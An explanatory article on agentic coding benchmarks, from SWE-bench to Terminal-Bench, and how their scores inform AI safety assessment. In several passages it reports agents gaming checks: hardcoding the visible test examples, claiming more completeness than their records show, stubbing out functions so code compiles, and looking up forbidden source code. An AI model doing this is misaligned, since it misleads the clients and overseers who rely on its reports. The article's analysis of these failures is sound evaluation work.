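# Agentic coding benchmarks and their use in AI safety assessment

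## How an agentic coding benchmark works

An agentic coding benchmark scores an AI system on a fixed set of software tasks, which the system attempts without human help in a real computing environment. The best known is SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released in October 2023. They took its tasks from past bug fixes in popular open-source programs. For each task, the AI system receives a bug report and the program's code from that time, then edits the code. It succeeds if the edited program passes the tests that the human maintainers wrote for the original fix. AI companies publish scores on SWE-bench and its successors when they release a model, and these scores have also contributed to assessments of how dangerous a model could be.

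An agentic coding benchmark tests a language model, a system that reads and produces text, together with a harness. The harness (or scaffold) is the software that gives the model tools, controls how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input, and passes its commands to the computer. A model becomes an agent when the harness runs it in a loop in which the model issues a command, receives the result, and selects its next action. *OpenHands* (2024) describes one such harness, an open platform through which a model edits files and executes code. The agent works in a repository, which holds a software project's code and the history of its changes. A patch is a set of changes to existing code, and a pull request is a patch that someone submits for a maintainer's approval. Hidden tests are programs, unseen by the agent, that check whether its code behaves as required.

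Safety assessors read coding scores because skill with software would matter in two kinds of harm. Misuse is harm that people do with the help of an AI system, such as by having an agent write tools for breaking into computers. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot readily correct or stop them. An agent that can finish long technical jobs alone would be able to do more in such a situation than one that needs help at every step. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI described autonomous software work as a key component of the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it tracks severe risks from its models. That wording is no longer current, but according to OpenAI's July 2026 post *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the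 results of such evaluations still inform the company's deployment and safety decisions. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also runs one of these benchmarks itself, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* charts the results since GPT-4o.

A coding score is evidence about a system's capability, meaning what it can do. Its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when nothing forces it, is a separate matter. For example, an agent that repairs 80% of faults could get the same score whether or not it follows its instructions while it works.

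### From one function to a whole repository

Earlier coding tests needed no agent. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues published in 2021, consists of 164 handwritten problems. Each gives the model the opening of a function and a description of what the function should return, and the model writes the rest in one go. It has no files to search and cannot run its code to check whether it works.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the steps in repairing a real program: read the issue (a bug report or feature request that users post on the project's page), explore the code, locate the fault, write the fix, and verify it. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 438,000 lines of code to search per task, in about 3,000 files, excluding test files. The human solution changed 32.8 lines on average, or roughly one in 13,000. The issue runs to about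 195 words and often describes a symptom without naming the file at fault.

Unlike a model completing a function, an agent can also learn from its own mistakes. It can write a short script that reproduces the fault, change the code, run the script again, and read the error message if the fault remains or a new one appears. A benchmark of this kind therefore measures persistence and tool use as well as the ability to write correct code, and an agent can fail if it lacks any of these. Not all agentic benchmarks use issues. In Terminal-Bench, for example, the agent carries out a variety of tasks at a command line.

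### How SWE-bench makes a task

Jimenez and colleagues wanted tasks that were hard for models but easy to grade, and they found them in work that programmers had already done. They began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories on GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code. They kept only pull requests that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files, which suggested that the contributor had written a test for the repair.

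Next, they added the contributor's tests to the old code for each candidate, ran them, and recorded which ones passed. Then they added the rest of the pull request and ran the same tests again. They kept only candidates that installed and ran, and that had at least one test that failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks from the 90,000 pull requests, about one in forty.

Each task is a record. According to the SWE-bench documentation, its fields include an identifier for the state of the repository before the fix, the text of the issue, the human-written patch that resolved it (the reference solution, or "gold patch"), the patch containing the new tests, and the names of the tests that determine the result. The agent receives only the issue text and the pre-fix code, while the grader keeps the other fields.

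The tests that count fall into two groups:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in. They show whether the agent has resolved the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests succeed both before and after the human fix. They are regression tests, there to catch an agent that repairs one thing and breaks another.

The median task has 51 regression tests, but only 40% of tasks have more than one fail-to-pass test. The other 60% rely on a single test to check whether the agent has fixed the fault.

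The grading software applies the agent's patch to the old code and runs both groups of tests. A task counts as resolved only if the patch applies and every test passes, so a patch that passes 120 of 121 tests scores the same as no patch. The resolve rate is the share of all tasks that are resolved. The grader does not compare the agent's code with the reference solution, so any change that produces the right behaviour should pass. This method takes few resources and gives agents some freedom, but audits have since found many tests that reject correct work.

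### One task from issue to verdict

The task django__django-11099 is small enough to follow from start to finish. Django is a widely used Python framework for building websites, and 11099 is the number of the pull request that contained the fix.

A user, Robert Grosse, reported the issue in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. He explained that Django checked new usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. Here `^` marks the start of the name, the brackets list the permitted characters (letters, digits, the underscore and four punctuation marks), the plus sign after the brackets allows one or more of them, and `$` marks the end. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a newline (the invisible character that ends a line of text) at the end of the name. The pattern would therefore accept "alice" followed by a newline, although it was meant to exclude such characters.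 Grosse proposed a pattern that begins with `\A` and ends with `\Z`, because `\Z` matches only at the very end of the name.

The developer who wrote the fix found that `^` and `\A` behaved alike in this setting and left the beginning alone. What remained was a change to one line:

```
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

Django has two username validators, one for plain English letters and one for letters of all scripts, and both contained the faulty line. The reference solution makes the same change in each, and Django's current source code still has the corrected lines.

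An agent starts with Grosse's text and the repository as it was before the fix. It could sensibly search for the names of the two validators, which would lead it to `validators.py`, and run a few lines of Python to confirm that a name with a newline at the end is accepted. It would then edit both lines, run its script again, and submit the patch. The issue text includes the cause and almost all of the fix, so most of the difficulty is in finding the file and not overlooking the second validator.

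The benchmark checks the agent's repair with tests that the agent has not seen. Debian's copy of Django's *test_validators.py*, taken from a later version, shows what such tests look like. Each validator has one test, which gives it a list of good names and a list of bad ones and checks that it raises an error for every bad name. Both lists of bad names include one that ends in a newline. The old code accepts that name without raising an error, so the test fails. With `\Z` in place, the validator raises the error and the test passes. The file also tests neighbouring functions. For instance, one test requires Django to reject the password "password". These tests serve as regression tests because they passed before the repair and should still pass after it.

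An agent that adopted Grosse's own pattern, with `\A` at the start, would pass because the pattern behaves the same as the reference solution, though its text differs. An agent that repaired only the English-letter validator would fail the other validator's test and receive no credit for the half it had fixed. An agent that changed the ending correctly but dropped the hyphen from the permitted characters would also fail, because "jean-marc" is among the names that must remain valid.

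This task is also in SWE-bench Verified, a later selection of 500 tasks. Each solved task adds 0.2 percentage points to the score, even if the repair would take an experienced engineer half a day.

### How SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro differ from the original

The issues and tests in the original SWE-bench set could be unclear to outsiders because contributors wrote them for colleagues who could ask questions. OpenAI suspected that some tasks were impossible for any agent and that the benchmark therefore understated what models could do. Working with the SWE-bench team, OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks.

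Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so one reviewer's serious objection was enough to remove a task. The filter excluded 68.3% of the tasks. From the rest, OpenAI kept as many of the long tasks as it could, then chose others at random to reach a total of 500. The company acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict, but accepted losing some good tasks to be more confident in the ones it kept.

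SWE-bench Verified, published in August 2024, is thus a cleaner set, and most of its tasks are short. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour, assuming the engineer could work out the solution. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) counted 161 tasks that, like the newline task, need a change of only one or two lines.

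Deng and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro to avoid such tasks. They excluded edits of ten lines or fewer, and their reference solutions change an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. The tasks come from business applications, developer tools and consumer programs written in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. The 1,865 tasks are divided into three sets. The public set has 731 tasks, and a published "SWE-Bench Pro score" nearly always refers to these. Scale keeps a held-out set of 858 private so that it can later check whether developers have tuned their models to the public tasks. The commercial set has 276 tasks from the private code of start-up companies. Deng and colleagues chose public-set repositories with licences that discourage commercial reuse, hoping that AI companies would leave the code out of their training data.

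Pro also differs in the information it gives the agent. Its makers had people rewrite vague tasks instead of discarding them. Each task has a problem statement in the style of an issue, a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on particular names, a description of the interface (the functions and classes that the tests use). In one example, the agent must extend Open Library, the Internet Archive's catalogue of books, to fall back on Google Books when other sources have no data on a title. The requirements name a function that the agent must write and specify that the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google Books returns more than one match. The hidden tests rely on these details, which nobody could guess from the issue.

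Deng and colleagues tested how much this help matters by giving agents the problem statement alone. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 8.2%. The researchers attribute the fall to tests that reject valid solutions for using the wrong names. This probably explains much of it, but an agent without the requirements also knows less about what the software should do, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Either way, a score on Pro reflects how well an agent builds to a detailed specification. It mostly does not measure how well the agent can work out what a client or user wants, which takes up a good deal of an engineer's time.

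| | SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2023 | August 2024 | September 2025 |
| Tasks | 2,294 | 500 | 1,865, of which 731 public |
| Languages | Python | Python | Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Go |
| Source of the task text | The original issue | The original issue | An issue-style text rewritten by people, with added requirements |
| Human checking | None of individual tasks | Three reviewers per task | Review of the tests and rewriting of the task text |

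### The scores since 2023

The best model in the first SWE-bench paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45 of 2,294. A search program selected files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote its patch from those files in a single response, without working as an agent. When the selected text was limited to 27,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. But Claude 2 resolved only 4.8% even when it was given exactly the files that the human programmer had edited, so poor search was only part of the problem. In 2024, SWE-agent, a harness that let a model search and edit the repository step by step, raised the best result to 12.5%.

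In August 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified with the best of several open-source harnesses, against 16% of the original set. The score doubled because the tasks changed. Verified leans towards easier tasks, which must account for some of the increase. But GPT-4o also did better among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed tasks that no agent could pass. The ten-month increase from 1.96% to 33.2% therefore reflects changes in tasks and methods as well as models.

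The top score on Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) argued that this slow rise was due more to the benchmark than to the models, because many of the remaining tasks had faulty tests and the models had seen some of the solutions in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, could reproduce the newline patch when given little more than the task's name. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same and use SWE-Bench Pro.

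Pro did not fill that role for long. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A good part of that 57-point rise may come from more generous test conditions. In the paper by Deng and colleagues, 23.3% is GPT-5's score with its reasoning length set to medium and a limit of 50 steps and $2. At the high setting, the same model scored 25.9% within those limits and 41.8% in the main results, for which the paper mentions the step limit but no cost limit. The best model in the main results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 43.6%. Measured from that score, the rise to 80.3% is about 37 percentage points, which is still very large for eight months.

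OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro on 8 July 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). The company had audited the public set and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The leading model's score of 80.3% is higher than the share of intact tasks, so it must have passed some of the broken ones too. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had dropped Pro from its rankings before OpenAI's announcement (The Decoder, *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*). The research institute Epoch AI now labels the older set "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

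OpenAI has thus withdrawn its support for both sets and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch rather than extract from old pull requests. Better tests alone would not make the tasks longer. In SWE-bench and both its successors, the agent receives a working program and makes one change to it. According to *SWE-Marathon* (2026), most agent benchmarks still consist of tasks about that size.

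## Tests in which the agent builds a whole system

An agent that fixes a bug works within decisions that other people have already made about the program. In 2026, several research groups published benchmarks that remove this support by having the agent start with little or no code and deliver a complete program.

Suppose the task is to write a C parser, a program that reads C code and works out its structure. The agent must choose how to represent a C program in memory and how to divide the parser into parts. It then has to pick an order of work, write tests for each part, and make sure that changing one part doesn't break another. Early mistakes take a lot of work to fix. If the agent represents types too simply, it may not notice until it reaches pointers to functions, when thousands of lines already depend on that choice.

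A company that gives an engineer a whole project instead of a bug report leaves such decisions to the engineer, who also has to judge when the work is finished. An agent that could do all this reliably would need people only to set the task.

Agents' scores fall even when they have to write a single feature rather than a whole system. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *FeatureBench* by removing features from 24 working Python repositories. They ran each feature's tests, recorded which functions the tests called, and removed those that the rest of the program did not need. The agent has to write the feature again, either inside the repository or from scratch, and is given the exact name, inputs and outputs of each function that the tests will call. All 200 tasks involve more than 100 lines of missing code. Claude Opus 4.5, which resolved 74.4% of tasks on SWE-bench, resolved 11.0% here,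 and the best result was 12.5%, from GPT-5.1-Codex. Part of the drop comes from requiring every test to pass, because each task has at least ten tests of the new feature. Opus 4.5 passed about 43% of these on average.

### SWE-AGI: building from a published standard

*SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets 22 tasks in which the agent builds a whole system from a technical standard. The systems include parsers, interpreters (programs that run code written in another language), decoders for binary files, and a SAT solver, which checks whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The researchers estimate that each system needs 1,000 to 10,000 lines of core code and would take an experienced developer weeks or months.

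The agent must write in MoonBit, a new language with little public code. Zhang and colleagues chose it so that models could not reproduce a finished program from their training data. That data will still include many C parsers written in other languages, so the choice probably does more to prevent models from copying code than from recalling a design.

Each task begins with a small starter repository containing the standard, the rules, about a tenth of the tests, and declarations that fix how other programs will call the system. In the C task, for example, one declared function takes C code and returns its structure, and another converts that structure into a standard text format that the tests can compare. The agent decides how to implement the declared functions. To pass, the project must compile and succeed in every hidden test.

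The agent can submit its work repeatedly, and the evaluator reports each time whether it has passed. This makes the test easier, because an agent whose program is still wrong knows to keep looking for errors. On SWE-bench, an agent that stops too early isn't told that its work is wrong.

GPT-5.3-Codex finished the C parser in 37 minutes. It wrote 3,624 lines and passed all 117 tests, at a cost of roughly $6. Claude Opus 4.6 also succeeded, in a little over an hour, while its predecessor Opus 4.5 passed only 53 of the tests. The full results for these models and GPT-5.2-Codex, by number of tasks passed, are as follows:

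| Model | Easy (6 tasks) | Medium (8) | Hard (8) | All (22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

The researchers set the difficulty mainly by the estimated amount of code. All four models solved every easy task but did worse on the hard ones. Six other models attempted only the easy tasks, and none solved more than two.

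Many of the failures were narrow. GPT-5.3-Codex failed the SAT solver task although it passed 4,295 of 4,312 tests. Opus 4.6 passed all of them. It also completed a parser for HTML5, the language of web pages, after twelve and a half hours, while GPT-5.3-Codex stopped work on that parser after about three hours with 86% of the tests passing. Opus 4.6 thus solved two hard tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex did not, although it solved four fewer tasks overall. With 22 tasks and a single reported result for each model on each, that gap is weak evidence about which model is better at software engineering.

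In the Python task, Opus 4.6 wrote almost 17,000 lines and passed none of the 653 tests, while the older Opus 4.5 passed 397. With that much code, a single fatal fault is a more likely cause of the zero than a complete lack of working parts. No model passed the task based on the JavaScript standard. GPT-5.2-Codex was still working on it after 42 hours, when the researchers graded its 33,000 lines, which passed 604 of 618 tests. GPT-5.3-Codex quit after 45 minutes, and its code passed 108.

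### Whether reading code is the bottleneck

Zhang and colleagues sorted the agents' logged actions into types such as reading the standard, reading code, writing code and debugging. On the hard tasks, reading code made up 41% of the actions of GPT-5.3-Codex, 50% of those of Opus 4.6 and 65% of those of GPT-5.2-Codex. Writing code made up 13% to 25%. The researchers concluded that reading is the main bottleneck once a codebase grows. An agent cannot keep a project of 10,000 lines in view, so it has to reopen its own earlier work to check how a part behaves before changing anything connected to it.

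The evidence for this is only suggestive. A count of actions does not show what limits success, since opening a file is quick and one writing step can produce hundreds of lines. The labels are also rough and depend on what each harness records. The most successful model, GPT-5.3-Codex, does not fit the pattern well either. Its share of reading fell from 46% on easy tasks to 41% on hard ones, while the share rose for the other three models. It also needed only 301 actions per hard task, against 1,676 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Large codebases seem to make agents spend much of their effort rereading, but a better agent can apparently manage with much less of it.

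### ProgramBench: rebuilding a program without its source code

In SWE-AGI, a published standard specifies what the system should do. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the agent a finished program. The agent can run the program and read its user documentation, but it cannot see the source code. It must write new source code, in any language and with any structure, that behaves the same way. For example, an agent rebuilding jq, a tool for searching data files, can give the original a damaged file and see which error message appears. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. The median original has 8,635 lines of code.

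To make the tests, Yang and colleagues had another agent run each original program with many different inputs and record the results, producing a median of 770 tests per program. The agent being tested never sees these tests, gets no test results before its final submission, and has no internet access. When the researchers allowed internet access in a separate trial, a panel of language models flagged rule-breaking in 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the original source code.

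None of the nine models fully reproduced any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests for six of the 200 programs (3%). These results are for the models of May 2026, but SWE-AGI had reported 19 successes out of 22 three months earlier with older models. Differences in conditions must account for much of the contrast. SWE-AGI gives an agent a written standard, a fixed interface, sample tests and repeated feedback on whether its work passes, while ProgramBench provides none of these. Some of the ProgramBench originals are also far larger, and an attempt fails if the program behaves differently in even one of hundreds of tests. Agents that fully reproduced no program may therefore still have written useful ones.

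Scores also depend on how much work the agent does before submitting. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 model calls per program, at a cost of 33 cents, and typically wrote nearly all its code in one step. Across all models, the agent chose to submit before reaching the limit of six hours or 1,000 steps in 98% of runs. Yang and colleagues infer that the limits did not hold the models back. But an agent that submits a poor copy with hours left has also failed to check its work, and a harness that made it continue might have raised its score.

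The rebuilt programs are also shorter than the originals and split into fewer files. Among those that passed at least three-quarters of their tests, the median was 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the human versions. The agents also wrote fewer and longer functions. The shorter length may partly reflect missing features, though shorter code can be better. Long functions in a single file are harder for the next person or agent to understand and change. ProgramBench does not penalise this because it tests only the first delivery.

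### When the agent has to question a client

A user who wants a new program seldom has a standard or a working copy to provide. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a short, vague request. These requests average 276 tokens, while the full requirements average 6,764. The agent can ask a simulated client up to 16 questions. The client is a language model that can reply only with answers the researchers prepared, so it cannot invent new requirements.

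The agent must deliver a working software project. The graders run it on a set of inputs and compare the outputs with those of a real open-source project. Some test cases come from the original project's tests, and others cover unusual inputs. Across 480 tasks in 12 programming languages, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most test cases (38.2%), followed by GPT-5.5 (37.2%). Depending on the model, only 1 to 13 of the 480 projects passed every case.

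Poor questioning explains only some of this. Opus 4.8 uncovered about 70% of the hidden requirements and GPT-5.5 about 74%, yet GPT-5.5 scored a point lower. In a trial on 50 smaller projects, Peng and colleagues gave the agents all the client's relevant answers at the start. Four of the six models still did worse than with the complete requirements document, which contained the same information in an orderly form. The agents apparently had trouble assembling scattered answers into a consistent plan and sticking to it.

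The score of the model GLM-5.1 on the smaller projects rose from 37.4% to 61.8% when the researchers put example inputs and outputs in the agent's working folder as files. The agent could already get the same examples by asking, so having checks ready to run seems to have helped it more than having access to the information in them.

### Agents that build other agents

A growing share of the software that companies commission is agents that do one recurring job, such as answering customers. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 test whether a coding agent can build such an agent. Neither involves training a model, which separate machine-learning engineering tests cover.

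*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) imitates a job for a business client, in which a coding agent must build a customer-service agent. The coding agent receives the kind of records a business keeps, including handbooks, chat transcripts, spreadsheets and recorded calls. In some tasks it can also question a simulated client who knows things the records omit. The coding agent must connect its product to the client's computer system, which may have faults, and keep the running cost of each conversation within a budget. Simulated customers then try to cancel a flight, for instance, or dispute a fee. A conversation succeeds if the client's database ends in the correct state and the customer has received the correct information.

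Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness scored highest among the coding agents, at 23.9% across 53 tasks. An expert working with a model built reference products that scored 82.2%. The expert was one of the benchmark's authors and knew the true requirements, so the 58-point gap does not show how an ordinary engineer would compare.

Most of the failures were in banking, which supplies 35 of the 53 tasks. Opus 5 scored 72.8% in retail and 5.9% in banking. The retail rules contain 119 separate facts, and the banking rules contain 2,969. In the largest banking tasks, the coding agents searched the records by keyword and opened fewer than 80 of roughly 1,700 files. Keyword search works well in code, where a function has one name, but it can miss a rule in a chat transcript because the rule can be phrased in any words.

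The coding agents also rarely asked the client questions, which made up 0.3% of their actions. In tasks where the client held some of the requirements, products scored 16% on average when the agent asked nothing and 50% when it asked at least four questions. Some of that difference may be due to easier tasks or better agents. In at least one case, though, not asking clearly hurt the result. An agent looked three times for a missing memo about a $2,500 minimum, then submitted its work without the figure, which the client would have given if asked.

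*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sets 25 broader tasks. In ten, the coding agent works from a written requirement to create a new agent for a job such as translating scientific documents. In another ten, it adds a capability to an existing product, and in the other five it tries to raise a working agent's score on an established benchmark. For the first twenty tasks, the coding agent sees two example cases, and the evaluators keep six others hidden. A language model grades each result from 0 to 100 against a list of points drawn from the requirement.

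The best average was 19.1 for new agents and 31.6 for added capabilities. In the remaining five tasks, no coding agent closed more than 5% of the distance to a perfect score on average. By the end of development, eleven of the new agents scored at least 90 on the examples the coding agents could see, but they averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of them had the two visible examples written directly into its code.

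A client who tried the two examples, glanced at the code and read the final report could easily have accepted a product that did not work. When a language model reviewed the source code without running it, the products that scored zero received almost the same marks as the others, excluding those from the weakest model tested. In nine of 61 final reports, the coding agent also claimed a level of completeness that its own records contradicted.

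### The port of Bun

Despite these low scores, agents have succeeded on a very large project. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and its command-line tool has more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate it from the language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year to translate it. The agents took 11 days in May 2026, using about 50 workflows (automated loops in which copies of the model write, review and correct code).

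Sumner spent about three hours with the model deciding how to translate common Zig patterns, recorded the rules in a guide, and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults without seeing the first one's reasoning. The first complete translation did not run, and at one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Once the copies had fixed those, they worked through Bun's existing tests. Within two days of the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

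Sumner also stepped in when the process went wrong. Two minutes into the main run, the copies began to undo each other's work through the shared version history, so he had the instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when the goal was to make the code compile, the copies replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

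Sumner has a conflict of interest, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5. However, outside evidence confirms that Anthropic ships the new version of Bun. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust source files. This doesn't show whether the new version has fewer faults than the old one.

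Sumner's agents had the complete original source code, a design to copy file by file, and a test suite with about a million checks that they could run as they worked, whereas an agent in ProgramBench has to discover the program's behaviour, invent a design and write its own tests. The Bun project is therefore weak evidence on whether agents can plan a large system. It does show that agents can carry out a well-defined job on half a million lines of code when an expert organises the work and corrects the method, a result that a test with a fixed harness or a six-hour limit would not have revealed. Half a million lines is about 60 times the length of the median original program in ProgramBench.

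A single success does not show how often such projects succeed, or how much of the result was due to the model, the test suite or the engineer. Sumner did not at first expect the port to work, and similar attempts that fail may never be published. Benchmarks count failures and give every model the same tasks. Repeated runs also matter, because a single attempt can lead readers to badly overrate a model. In a trial by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol built the same tutoring feature three times under identical conditions and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.

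Whether results with or without human help are better evidence for a safety assessor depends on the harm in question. A skilled person who wanted to misuse an agent could prepare, supervise and correct it much as Sumner did, so unassisted scores can understate that risk. In a loss-of-control scenario, unassisted results are better evidence because no cooperative expert would be there to notice that the agents are overwriting each other's files.

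## How the test setup changes the score

Sumner's port of Bun went well partly because he kept improving the conditions the agents worked in. Nobody helps the agent during a benchmark, but whoever runs the test still chooses the harness, the hardware, and the limits on time and compute.

These choices explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has at least four published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on the command line. According to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported 88.0%, while Anthropic measured about 81%. The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists two more scores, 83.4% and 78.2%, from different harnesses. A benchmark score therefore depends on the harness, machine and budget as well as the model.

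### What a Terminal-Bench task contains

Epoch AI describes a Terminal-Bench task as a folder with an instruction, a container and a test script. A container is a sealed-off environment with its own files and programs, and many containers can share one large machine. The agent works inside the container until it considers the task finished, and the test script then checks the result.

In the Terminal-Bench task `bn-fit-modify`, for instance, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several quantities depend on one another. It can install ready-made statistics packages or code the mathematics itself. While SWE-bench grades a patch, Terminal-Bench can grade whatever the agent leaves behind, which in recent versions includes databases, compiled programs and musical scores.

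A group led by Stanford University and the Laude Institute, which hosts the project, has revised the benchmark several times. The dates in this table come mainly from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a results page by a company that supports the work:

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks, and new software (Harbor) to run them |
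| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | A new and much harder set |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | New limits on time, memory and processing power; 8 tasks removed and 19 repaired |
| 4.1 | By November 2026 | 66 | Same tasks, updated test programs |

*Terminal-Bench 2.1* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that eight of the 28 tasks repaired in that version had allowed too little memory, processing power or time for at least one valid approach to finish consistently.

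Terminal-Bench 3.0 followed because the best agents' scores had become close together. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 4.9 percentage points apart on version 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on 3.0, according to the Terminal-Bench team. In version 3.0, agents have internet access but are told not to look up solutions, and they know their time limit.

Terminal-Bench's version number now indicates which old results are still usable. When the first digit changes, the tasks or the agents' working conditions have changed, so the team has to run the agents again. When only the second digit changes, the team can regrade the agents' existing work. By this rule, version 4.1 is a regrade. Consistently with this, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* describes it as the same 66 tasks with updated test programs.

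### Memory, processing power and time

Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in its computer cluster, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the mismatch to how the cluster enforced its limits.

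Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Container software has one setting for the amount it reserves for a container and another for the limit at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. The official leaderboard used a service that tolerated such spikes.

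To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on the same tasks under six settings, ranging from strict enforcement of the recommended amount (1x) to no ceiling. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% of attempts at 1x to 2.1% at 3x and 0.5% without a ceiling. The score rose by 6 points in total, more than chance would plausibly explain.

About two-thirds of that rise came above 3x. Between 1x and 3x, errors fell by 3.7 points, but the score changed by no more than chance could explain because most of the attempts that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. Above 3x, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Avoided crashes would account for less than half of that gain even if every one had become a success. The rest came from agents succeeding with methods that the tighter limits had ruled out.

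In the Bayesian network task, for example, some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data analysis. If memory is tight, the container runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's built-in tools, which takes much less memory. Raising the memory limit therefore shifts the advantage from agents that use little memory to agents that make good use of memory-intensive tools, so the two settings test partly different skills.

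The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several Claude models, but it did not rigorously test models from other companies. Its engineers also saw scores change with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though they did not measure this.

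Anthropic recommends setting the ceiling far enough above the reserved amount to prevent most crashes, but not so far that it raises scores by more than the noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that was three times the reserved amount. The company also recommends being sceptical of any lead of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their settings.

The Terminal-Bench team used this method to set the limits for version 4.0 and gave every task eight hours. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), a post by one of the benchmark's reviewers, explains that agents had failed some version 3.0 tasks because the limits were too low to complete them.

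The new version raised some models' scores far more than others'. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost level on 3.0, at 33.8% and 34.4%. A month later, Fable 5 led by 44.5% to 37.3% on 4.0, with each model in the same harness as before. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the changed limits, because the team also removed and repaired tasks, and chance plays a part.

### The harness

Scores can differ more between harnesses than Anthropic found them to differ between machines. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboard scores for Claude Opus 4.6 in nine harnesses, ranging from 58.0% in Anthropic's own Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode. Gorinova and colleagues work at the software company Tessl and have built a harness, so they have an interest in the subject, but the scores come from the public leaderboard.

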